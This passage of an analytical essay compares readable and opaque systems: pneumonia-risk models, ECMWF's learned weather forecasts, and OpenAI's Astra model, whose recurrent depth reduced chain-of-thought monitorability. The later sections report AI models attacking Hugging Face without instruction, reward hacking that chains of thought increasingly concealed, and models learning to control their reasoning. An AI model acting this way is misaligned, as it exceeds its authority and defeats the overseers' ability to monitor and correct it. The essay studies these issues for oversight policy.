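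The team was therefore right to suspect that the network had other faults. But they had found only one of several faults by reading the rules of a readable program. This supports Rudin's argument that readable models help people find problems in their data, but it also suggests that people can read a model and miss a lot.

Whether such a pattern is a fault depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) points out that the uncorrected model would suit a health insurer. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally get, and asthmatics with pneumonia normally get very good care.

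### Two ways to forecast the weather

ECMWF supplies forecasts to 35 countries. It has a physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), and a learned one, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). Both start from an estimate of the current weather, called the analysis, which ECMWF produces by combining an earlier short-range forecast with about 60 million observations from satellites, planes, buoys and other sources. The IFS then uses the laws of physics to calculate how the weather will change across a grid with points 9 kilometres apart.

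The AIFS is a neural network that learned from past weather instead. In *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) explain that they first trained it on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022, then adjusted it (called fine-tuning) using ECMWF's own analyses from 2016 to 2022. The network takes the current weather and the weather six hours ago and predicts the weather six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next six hours. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes about two and a half minutes on one chip.

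ECMWF tried the AIFS in public from October 2023 and made it an official service alongside the IFS on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that the AIFS was better on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, with gains of up to 20 percent, and that it used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. That July, ECMWF added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather. The centre still considered the IFS indispensable for fine detail.

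ECMWF couldn't simply replace the physics-based IFS with the AIFS, because the AIFS needs the analysis, which the IFS helps to produce. But the AIFS needed little computing power to run alongside the IFS. Other researchers have begun to build networks that forecast directly from observations, so learned systems may not always depend on physics-based ones in this way.

The network also produced impossible weather. An early version forecast negative amounts of rain, and sometimes more rain from convection, the rising of warm air, than rain in total. Moldovan and colleagues fixed the first problem by replacing the network's raw output x with

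max(0, x),

so that any negative amount became zero. They fixed the second by making the network predict convective rain as a fraction of the total, between 0 and 1. These limits improved the rain forecasts considerably. They are a cheap way to put some understanding into an opaque system, although they don't make the network obey other laws, such as the conservation of energy.

After the launch, the AIFS did very well at first, but then its maps began to show blobs of rain far from any real weather system, a new fault that slides from ECMWF (2026) call "rain pox". One cause was that a new version of the IFS had changed the soil moisture in the analysis. On 27 August 2025, six months after the launch, ECMWF released a new version of the AIFS to correct a rain problem, presumably this one.

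### The test of early 2026

In 2026 ECMWF prepared a larger upgrade of the IFS, with better treatment of the ocean, sea ice and heavy rain. Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry tested its effect on learned models beforehand (*Farewell to the external AI models*, 2026). From 21 January to 20 March, they gave each model starting data from the upgraded system and compared its errors with those it made using the old data. They tested the AIFS and four models from technology companies, which ECMWF had been running as an experiment.

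After the upgrade, the physics-based forecasts improved. Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet did about as well as before, while Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and the AIFS got worse. By the sixth day, GraphCast's forecasts for north-eastern Europe and Russia were colder and less accurate than before, possibly because the upgrade had changed the sea ice.

The three models that got worse were the ones that had been fine-tuned. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues explain that the best forecasts require fine-tuning, but that it also makes a model more sensitive to the exact kind of data it starts from. A manager who picked the learned model with the best scores in 2025 would probably have picked one of the more fragile ones.

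By making its data more realistic, the centre itself caused a distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions in which a model learned and those in which people use it. People usually worry about shifts that come from outside, such as when a hospital buys new laboratory equipment.

ECMWF stopped running the four outside models when the upgrade went live on 12 May 2026. The test had prompted the decision, but ECMWF had other reasons too. Aurora and Pangu-Weather didn't forecast rain, the developers of GraphCast and FourCastNet had produced newer models, and several national weather services had begun to publish their own machine-learning forecasts.

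*Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how ECMWF retrained the AIFS with five months of data from early versions of the upgraded IFS. When the final training step used this data alone, the network either fitted those months too closely or didn't learn enough from them. Mixing the new data with the older analyses worked better. With the upgraded data, the new AIFS did better than the old one, but its errors for temperatures near the ground in parts of the Arctic were up to 30 percent larger than the old system's had been before the upgrade. ECMWF measured those errors against its own analysis. When it used observations instead, the version of the AIFS that produces many forecasts was still generally better than the IFS at Arctic temperatures.

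Chantry and colleagues expect that more months of data will help the next version. ECMWF (2026) told users in a presentation that future upgrades of the IFS would very probably require upgrading the AIFS as well. The energy figure leaves out this retraining, so a manager comparing the costs of the two systems would need to add it.

### Forecasting records

Rare events hardly affect an average score, but they often do the most damage. Earlier studies of single events had given mixed results: learned models predicted the tracks of cyclones better but their strength worse. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) therefore tested forecasts of record-breaking weather on a large scale. They looked for times in 2018 and 2020 when temperature or wind broke the local record for that month from 1979 to 2017. They counted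 162,751 heat records for 2020 alone, although one heatwave can produce many because each place and time counts separately.

Most of the learned models had smaller errors than a single high-resolution IFS forecast across all the weather of 2020, but the IFS was better on record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme value in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models were interpolating between past weather patterns, while the equations of physics also apply to unprecedented weather.

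Statisticians objected to the way Zhang's team chose the cases. Testing only on occasions when a record fell favours any model that forecasts records too often, because a model that predicted a record every day would never miss one. Zhang's team knew about this problem, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma, and ran other tests that counted false alarms, where the IFS also did better.

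In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) turned each model's forecasts into probabilities by fitting them to the weather that followed, then scored the probabilities against that same weather. The scores therefore show how informative each model could be after an ideal correction. The learned models were more informative about extremes in most settings.

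Zhang then joined several of these critics to test four models on records from 2022. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report how often each model missed records and raised false alarms. For every 1,000 heat records, their rates work out as follows:

| | IFS | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Records forecast correctly | 531 | 268 |
| Records missed | 469 | 732 |
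| False alarms | 990 | 112 |

Which is better depends on what the mistakes cost. If a missed record costs M and a false alarm costs F, the IFS is the better choice when

469M + 990F < 732M + 112F,

which is when M is more than about 3.3 times F. A city that opens cooling centres in a heatwave might well think that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and would choose the IFS. An electricity company that pays for extra power every time it expects a record might choose Aurora. One of the scores that Biegert, Zhang and colleagues tried does the opposite of what the city would want. It can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, and the learned models generally did better on it at longer ranges.

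The four models contained roughly similar amounts of information about extremes and differed mostly in how readily they forecast one. The city could therefore also use Aurora and issue a warning whenever its forecast came within a degree or two of the record, if past forecasts showed that this worked.

Learned models may forecast too few records because many are trained to minimize the average squared error. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 30 or 40 degrees, and the record is 38. A forecast of 35 has an expected squared error of 25, while a forecast of either 30 or 40 has one of 50. A model trained this way will therefore learn to forecast 35, even though there is an even chance of a record. A single run of a physics-based model will give something like 30 or 40, so it will sometimes forecast the record correctly.

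Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, avoided this problem by comparing sets of forecasts instead of single ones. They tested two learned systems from Google DeepMind against the IFS on heat in 2022, using the Brier score,

(1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the forecast probability of a record and oᵢ is 1 if the record fell and 0 if it didn't. Three days ahead, the better learned system's score was 24 percent lower, and therefore better, than that of the IFS. Between 39 and 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every one of the 50 IFS forecasts, compared with 9 to 21 percent for the learned systems. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was above all the IFS forecasts made 36 and 12 hours earlier, while the learned systems still gave such heat a reasonable chance.

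Zhang and colleagues had written in April that learned systems of this kind would probably have the same trouble with records. That now looks wrong for heat records. But many weather services correct the IFS forecasts statistically before using them, and a simple correction like this reduced the share of missed records to between 9 and 16 percent. The learned systems still had better Brier scores.

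The result also depends on which temperature data the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's analysis, which contained 795,818 heat records for 2022. The reconstruction that many learned models train on contained 622,799, and only 317,268 records appeared in both. When the researchers scored the forecasts against the reconstruction instead, the IFS had the better Brier score for records at some times of day. Readings from 5,778 weather stations are probably the fairest test, since neither learned system trained on them directly. The learned systems also scored better on that test, but by a smaller margin, 7 to 10 percent for forecasts three days ahead.

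Wessel and colleagues studied one year and only heat, so the case for physics is still stronger for record wind and cold. The averaging problem may not explain all of Zhang's results, because the IFS's advantage was largest for forecasts a day or two ahead, when there should be less uncertainty to average over. For heat, however, a service that can publish probabilities now has better evidence for using a learned system than for relying on physics alone.

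### Errors, victims and fallbacks

ECMWF finds out within days whether a forecast was right. The rain pox was visible on a map, and the centre could measure the effect of the 2026 upgrade before it went live. Even so, the centre took months to release a correction for the rain, and record-breaking weather is too rare for a few weeks of checking to reveal much about how well the centre forecasts it.

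The pneumonia team could have run its network in the background in a similar way, while doctors carried on as usual, and compared its predictions with what happened. But this wouldn't have exposed the asthma problem. Doctors would have kept sending asthmatics to intensive care, most of them would have lived, and the network would have looked right. Treatment affects the outcomes used to check the predictions, which doesn't happen when a weather service checks a forecast. The manager with the infection software therefore needs to ask whether the patients in her data did well because they were in little danger or because doctors treated them quickly.

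Cooper and colleagues wanted any such model to be checked carefully in use, preferably in randomised trials. A trial could have shown what happens to patients at home, but sending home asthmatics whom doctors knew to be in danger would have been unethical, so the team had to rely on medical knowledge for those patients.

The mistakes would also have affected different people. An error in the pneumonia network would have harmed particular groups, such as asthmatics, who might be too few to change the average score much. Errors in the AIFS are spread over many countries, and most people who use its forecasts directly are professionals who can also check the IFS. Being able to check the IFS protects the public less during a record heatwave, when the people most at risk have no say in which forecast their weather service trusts.

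Both organisations had a fallback. Doctors could continue to decide whom to admit, though this meant some unnecessary hospital stays, and ECMWF could use the IFS. Running two systems also warns forecasters of possible errors when the forecasts disagree. But disagreement can't reveal a fault that both systems share, and the IFS and the AIFS share their starting data. In Pittsburgh, the neural network and logistic regression had learned from the same kind of hospital records, so both would probably have predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma.

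## How AI companies weigh readable reasoning against performance

Research managers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can't choose an understood approach, because all their leading language models are neural networks that nobody can fully explain. But they can influence how much of a model's reasoning people can read. In September 2026 OpenAI released Astra, its most capable model, and reported that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. In a paper he co-wrote fourteen months earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked developers to take this kind of loss of monitorability into account.

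### What people can see in a chain of thought

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, called a chain of thought, before answering a hard question. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why people can learn something by reading a chain of thought. Models can't solve hard tasks without writing things down, and they often write things down on easier tasks too.

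Almost all leading models are transformers, networks in which information passes through a stack of layers once for every token. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it again, which is why the model has to write out long calculations. Suppose a model has 60 layers, each layer can do one step of a calculation, and a problem takes 600 steps that must happen in order. The model needs ten passes, so it has to write at least nine intermediate notes before it can answer.

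People can usually follow these notes because the model first learned to write from human text. But they see only part of the reasoning, since everything that happens within a pass stays in the network's internal numbers. A chain of thought therefore gives people some readable steps, but it doesn't explain why the model works or guarantee anything about its errors.

Training affects how informative a model's chain of thought is. If a company rewards only the final answer, training doesn't directly push the model to make its reasoning look good. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable. OpenAI gave up fairly little by hiding it, because this also made it harder for other companies to train models on the text.

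Astra was a harder test of how much OpenAI valued readable reasoning. Not long before, in July 2026, several OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist, pointed out that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*).

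### Running the layers again

Recurrent depth means running the same layers several times before the model writes a token. Engineers also call this design a looped transformer. If *h* stands for the numbers inside the network and *F* for one run through the looped layers, the model computes

h₁ = F(h₀), h₂ = F(h₁), …, hᵣ = F(hᵣ₋₁)

and writes a token only after the last run. If the 60-layer model runs all its layers twice, it can do 120 steps per token and needs only four notes to solve the 600-step problem. If it runs them ten times, it can solve the problem without writing any notes.

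Reusing the same weights lets a small network do the work of a deeper one. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a company can therefore get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. Kahn notes that many business customers were complaining about the cost of the most advanced models. A manager who rejected the technique would therefore give up savings as well as some performance.

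### What researchers asked for in 2025

Pachocki co-wrote the July 2025 paper with 40 others, including researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They called the ability to read a model's reasoning a fragile opportunity. They said new designs that reason without text were one of the things that could end it, and cited an early paper on recurrent depth as an example.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create tests of monitorability, publish the results in each model's system card (the safety document released with it) and use them when deciding what to train and release. A company might consider whether to adopt a design whose reasoning people couldn't monitor. If it released a model with that design, it should explain the decision in the system card. If monitorability fell during training, the company might go back to an earlier version of the model.

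They thought a small loss of monitorability could be justified, though, if a training method dramatically improved a model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people want. They were speaking for themselves, not their employers. They didn't say how large a loss would be too large, so a manager who read the paper would know what to weigh but could still justify almost any decision.

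### What people reported about Astra and what OpenAI confirmed

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, *The Information*'s *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model used recurrent depth, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of its development. According to the article, the technique had improved Astra's performance but meant that the model would reveal less of its thinking.

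Pachocki replied on social media about four hours later. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary on the case, quotes his statement in full. He wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and said the depth of the calculation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He agreed that monitoring was getting harder, but said the reasons didn't depend on changes in architecture.

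Hashim points out that Pachocki didn't deny using recurrence. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the technique so that people could still read the model's reasoning. So Astra very likely uses some recurrent depth, and the total depth is very likely modest. But we can't tell from Pachocki's number how many times Astra repeats its layers or how much the repetition helps.

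OpenAI itself confirmed the loss of monitorability in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reporting that Astra tended to write shorter and less informative chains of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When Astra wrote at greater length, most of the difference disappeared, although it remained in a few tests.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested how well Astra could do competition mathematics without writing any working. It measured the model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a person would take on problems that the model solves half the time. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that its testing time was limited and that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

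### What OpenAI got in return

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a computer security test. These scores don't show what recurrent depth added, because the model also benefited from large investments in other parts of its training. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare the monitorability, cost and scores of two models that were alike except for the repeated layers. Its managers could order such a comparison, but outsiders can't run it.

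The company also considered Astra better behaved. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. This looks like the trade Korbak and colleagues thought a company could defend, with less monitorability but better alignment. But a model that is harder to monitor may also get fewer flags for the same behaviour:

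true ratio of misbehaviour = ratio of flags × (old detection rate / new detection rate).

Suppose monitors caught 80 percent of the old model's misbehaviour and 60 percent of the new one's. Half as many flags would then mean two thirds as much misbehaviour. If the monitors caught only 40 percent of the new model's misbehaviour, there would be no improvement. A fall from 80 to 40 percent seems unlikely, because OpenAI's monitors read a model's actions as well as its reasoning, and they could learn slightly more from Astra's actions alone than from its predecessor's. The improvement is therefore probably real, but may be smaller than it looks. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of OpenAI's main evidence for good alignment came from reading chains of thought. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card telling readers to interpret the alignment results alongside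 the limits of its monitoring.

### The critics' fear of a precedent

Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, wrote that it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He had already gathered from the article that the amount of hidden reasoning was probably limited, but his biggest concern was that OpenAI would keep increasing it until the model hardly needed text.

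Some critics became less worried once they knew the depth. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI, first called the news "very bad if true" and later called the clarification "great news", though he still wanted companies to go no further. Others had thought the first reaction was excessive, because running layers twice has much the same effect as having twice as many layers, and companies had been adding layers for years.

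Kahn found that several experts worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further if OpenAI made it look normal. One doubling of depth leaves most hard reasoning in the text, but if each of five successive models is up to twice as deep as the one before, the last could be 32 times as deep as the original. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is therefore better than a comparison with last year's model, because GPT-4 is a fixed baseline.

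### Two explanations for the loss

On 6 September, Pachocki gave a fuller answer in his essay. He called monitoring chains of thought OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training works in new situations, and wrote that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them much more capable without any written reasoning. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.)

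Tomek Korbak, a lead author of the 2025 paper who had since joined OpenAI, also blamed the jump in intelligence rather than the architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this. Based on Astra's general ability, it would have expected a time horizon of five to nine minutes without written working, but the measured figure was 30.9 minutes, at least three times as long. Recurrent depth could explain the difference, but so could problems Astra had seen before or some other change in training.

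The cause matters to a manager because it determines what can be done. If it is recurrent depth, OpenAI could remove that from the next model and accept a higher cost, but if it is general ability, the company can't avoid the loss without giving up some of the progress it is working for. According to the commentary, everyone should therefore hope that OpenAI's explanation is wrong.

### OpenAI's November study

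Two months later OpenAI published a study of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, including Pachocki. It used two measurable stand-ins for monitorability. One was how much a model can do without a chain of thought. The other was how well it can control its chain of thought when told to, for example by writing its working only in lower-case letters. A model that can't control the form of its working probably can't disguise the content either.

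They found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining could do more without written reasoning. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and if it improves to one in eight, its perplexity falls to 8. Pretraining exists to lower this number, so on this evidence managers lose some monitorability simply by succeeding at ordinary work.

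Some changes in architecture also increased what models could do without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models could improve their control over their written reasoning. The study gives some support to Pachocki's explanation in September, since pretraining does matter, but it also confirms that architecture can matter. Neither finding establishes how much each contributed to Astra's decline. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear and thinks the public evidence is consistent with a significant contribution from greater depth.

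Wang and colleagues call both proxies imperfect. The proxies measure what a model can do, which may differ from what a monitor would see. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and a model that can follow instructions about its reasoning may never disguise it. Wang and colleagues still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as companies scale them up.

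In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but opinion at the company changed quickly. Among chains of thought of similar length, GPT-5.5 followed instructions about its reasoning 1.7 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and Astra 60.9 percent. A manager who planned a long research programme around readable reasoning in March would have had to reconsider by September.

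In a December 2026 post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover asks every leading company to publish, as OpenAI has, how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without written reasoning. Before paying for a larger pretraining run, managers could then estimate how much monitorability they were likely to lose.

### Measuring depth before training

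People outside OpenAI had trouble judging Pachocki's "factor of two" because they didn't know exactly what he was counting. Three researchers at Google DeepMind had already defined a suitable measure, opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of a model's calculation steps that doesn't pass through anything people can read, such as the written chain of thought.

Redwood Research worked out a more exact version. For an ordinary transformer it is roughly

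depth = L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token, n is the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Take a model with 60 layers, a d of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens. The two logarithms are 13 and 17, so the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160.

If the company doubles d, the depth rises only to 5,400, although the model becomes much larger. If it runs all the layers twice, the depth doubles to 10,320. If it lets the model take 1,000 reasoning steps without text, the depth exceeds five million. The measure therefore rises little with ordinary growth but sharply with the designs that worry critics. No openly available model that reasons in text had a depth above 17,000. Redwood estimates that even one doubling through recurrent depth is equivalent to years of growth under the older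 design. Pachocki's number is therefore reassuring about Astra but less so about where model design is heading.

A company can calculate the depth from a design before training begins, when changing the design costs least and there is no model yet for monitorability tests. Redwood has proposed that companies share information about how far their designs allow reasoning outside text. Depth would be a convenient number to publish, and competitors could probably learn little from it about how the model works.

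But two models with the same depth can differ a lot in how readable their reasoning is, because the measure doesn't account for most later training. It also gives a misleadingly high result for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Redwood attributes to a flaw in its own definition of depth. Depth is therefore more useful for deciding which models to question than for judging them, and companies would still need to test the finished model.

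Disclosure may not remain entirely voluntary. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that under the European Union's code of practice for AI, the kind of report the 2025 paper requested becomes a filing to the EU's AI Office. Such a filing wouldn't necessarily inform the public. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, compared the argument over Astra to people on social media guessing at the finances of a company with no audited accounts. He wanted independent experts to examine companies' designs and report their opinions to the government and the public.

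### Keeping or recovering readable reasoning

The best evidence that training choices can preserve readable reasoning comes from an experiment in the safety document for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* quoted in October 2026 (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any model it sold, in which the reward depended partly on the chain of thought. It looked for reward hacking, which is getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

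The chain of thought omitted 11.2 percent of these shortcuts at the start of the run and 36.4 percent by the end. The model also took more shortcuts, so anyone who relied on its written reasoning would have thought it was improving when it was getting worse. In a comparable run where the chain of thought was hidden from the training process, it mentioned shortcuts about as often as before. A company can therefore avoid some of this loss by leaving the chain of thought out of the reward, though reversing the loss is harder and this is one small experiment.

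OpenAI hopes to reverse it too. In September the company was looking for training methods that encourage readable reasoning without teaching models to hide things, and Pachocki wanted to combine reading the text with monitors that examine the network's internal numbers. He was hopeful, but the research was still in progress.

Managers can also have a model write out more of its reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor, and most of Astra's deficit disappeared when it wrote more. But longer reasoning uses more computing power, so the company would lose some of the savings that make recurrent depth attractive.

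### What companies have promised

OpenAI's policy is not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but it has reported doing so by accident with several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant. It found no clear harm and kept the policy. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes a similar accident at Anthropic. Accidents at companies with this much expertise suggest that such a rule needs automatic checks.

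With Astra, OpenAI also promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that alignment training carries over to new situations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that the company didn't say how it might define the limit. Without a definition, nobody can tell whether a future OpenAI model has exceeded the limit, whereas everyone could tell whether R1 had met the 75 percent target that Digital's managers set.

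Other companies seem to have promised less. Adler spoke of a redline, but the 2025 paper didn't bind any employer. After the Astra report, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, another of the paper's authors, called for companies to make a joint commitment, which suggests that none existed. Cheng also noted that Anthropic's published safety roadmap included no goal for alignment. Without a test, a company may not know what it has lost. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its chain of thought than any current model, but the standard test for this didn't exist when Google released it.

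The lawyers Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue for a firmer rule, that companies shouldn't make models more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise them, because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. Winter (2026) gives the full case in *Suspicious Minds*. Taken literally, their rule would exclude much more than recurrent depth, including most of the progress that companies are paying for if Wang and colleagues are right about pretraining.

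### Specialists facing the same choice

The managers in earlier cases, such as Allen Sears at DARPA, often couldn't judge the technical arguments. Pachocki could, because he had helped write the warning and understood the technique, and OpenAI had better data than its critics. If managers gave up understanding for performance mainly out of ignorance, OpenAI should have been among the least likely companies to do it.

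One possible explanation is that he judged that little would be lost. Astra's depth was modest, monitors that could see both actions and reasoning still worked fairly well, and he believed that most of the loss would have happened anyway. On this view, OpenAI made a saving and lost little by it, and the case is an example of careful weighing. This explanation would be easier to accept if OpenAI published a comparison of Astra with and without the repeated layers.

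Ease of measurement probably also played a part. Pachocki writes that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. A team that proposes recurrent depth can show its managers a higher score and a lower computing bill within weeks. A colleague who objects has to argue about monitorability, which has several tests but no agreed minimum. As in DARPA's speech programme, work with a clear score has an advantage, even when everyone involved knows what the score leaves out.

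Competition is the other likely influence. Pachocki writes in his essay that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier, though he adds that greatly speeding up such research isn't necessarily what researchers should collectively do. He was explaining the company's general direction, not its choice of architecture, and no public record shows what OpenAI's managers said when they approved Astra's design. But a manager who thinks this way will find it hard to turn down a technique that makes models cheaper, especially if a rival might soon adopt it.

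A company that gives up some readable reasoning gets all the savings, while the public and other companies share the risk. Better technical advice wouldn't change that. Pachocki seems to recognise the problem. Three days after releasing Astra, he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

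## Decision rules and what each does for safety

To avoid leaving her limits vague, as OpenAI did with Astra, a manager can write down a decision rule for choosing between approaches before she sees the results. She can pick from at least seven rules, which differ in what she must give up and which dangers they reduce. The infection software shows why these differences matter.

### What a four-point lead is worth

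The network makes 80 mistakes per thousand patients and the rules make 120, so the network saves 4 mistakes in every 100 decisions. Count each of those mistakes as a cost of 1. Suppose the network also fails now and then in a way the rules wouldn't, at a cost of 1,000 each time. The costs would be in that proportion if one ordinary mistake in a thousand killed a patient and a rare failure always did. If r is the chance of a rare failure in any one decision, the network is the better choice when

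1,000 × r < 0.04,

so r has to be below 0.00004, or 4 failures per 100,000 decisions. At exactly 4 the hospital breaks even. At 10 it loses more lives to the rare failures than it saves by being right more often.

A test of ordinary size would rarely reveal the problem. If the true rate were 4 per 100,000, about 96 percent of tests on 1,000 patients would include no rare failures.

### Funding the best score

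The easiest rule to apply is to give both teams the same test and back whichever scores higher. A manager can use it without understanding either program, and it stops her from favouring the team she likes. She has to assume that the test cases resemble future ones and that the scoring weights each mistake correctly.

In the example she would choose the network, whatever its rate of rare failures. Giving those failures their proper weight of 1,000 wouldn't help much, because 96 tests out of 100 would contain none. In nearly all the others, a single failure would count for 25 times the network's gain and she would choose the rules, so her decision would depend mostly on whether a rare failure happened to occur in the test.

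Supporters of the network can reply that its 40 fewer mistakes were measured, while the rare failures are a guess. That is a good argument where people notice mistakes quickly and can undo them, as with most speech recognition errors. It would have been a poor argument in Pittsburgh, because the pneumonia team had already found one dangerous pattern and didn't know how many more there were.

### Setting a margin

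She could instead keep the readable program unless the network beats it by a margin fixed in advance. This makes sense if readable steps have a benefit that the score doesn't measure, such as the chance to find a fault before it hurts anyone. She can set the margin with the break-even calculation. If she expects 2 rare failures per 100,000 decisions, they will do as much harm as 2 ordinary mistakes per 100 decisions, so the network has to make at least 2 fewer ordinary mistakes per 100 than the program.

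The manager also has to allow for chance in the measured lead. If each team tested its program on a different 1,000 patients, the 4-point lead would have a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the true lead could be as small as 1.4. With 2,500 patients each, the true lead would probably be at least 2.3, and the network would pass. Testing both programs on the same patients usually reduces the uncertainty further.

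The hospital loses accuracy under this rule whenever the network's lead falls just short of the one required. With a lead of 1.9 points, it would accept 19 extra mistakes per thousand patients to avoid failures that may never happen. A poor network can also pass if nobody has tried hard to build a good readable program, since a weak baseline is easy to beat.

A manager who sets no margin has in effect chosen a margin of zero. That choice is as open as any other to the criticism that margins are arbitrary because nobody knows the rate of rare failures. Where the best readable and opaque models perform almost equally well, as they did in the heart attack study, even a small margin would leave the hospital with a program people can check, with almost no loss in performance.

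### Paying in stages

Until either program is ready for patients, the manager can fund both in stages and decide again after each stage, as DARPA did with neural networks in 1988. She has to support two teams for a while, and this works only if early results are some guide to later ones.

Funding research in stages is useful only if somebody is willing to stop between them. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned to give £18 million to one non-profit group for machine-learning research. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who ran the programme, recalls telling colleagues that they would probably select nobody. Commercial AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the abilities he had meant to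 pay for. He hadn't thought of cancelling so close to the deadline until ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and they did. A manager could make stopping easier by listing "fund nobody" among the possible results from the start.

Introducing a program in stages protects patients mainly because few people depend on it while it is new. But stages don't make rare failures easier to see, and a run of successes can make everyone overconfident. After 10,000 decisions without a rare failure, the true rate could still plausibly be 30 per 100,000.

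### Running both and keeping a fallback

The hospital could use the network but keep the rules running alongside it, as ECMWF does with its two forecasting systems. Doctors would then re-examine any patient for whom the two gave different results.

Suppose both programs are wrong about the same 50 patients in every thousand. The rules are then wrong about another 70 and the network about another 30, so they disagree on 100 patients. If doctors review those 100 and get 90 right, the total is 60 mistakes, compared with 80 for the network alone. If doctors get only 70 right, the total is also 80, and the hospital has paid for 100 extra reviews without reducing mistakes.

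A fallback can also make rare failures less dangerous. If the comparison catches three quarters of them in time, the network can fail up to 16 times per 100,000 decisions before it becomes the worse choice. Nobody can measure the share caught without seeing some failures, so a manager should be careful about relying on that figure.

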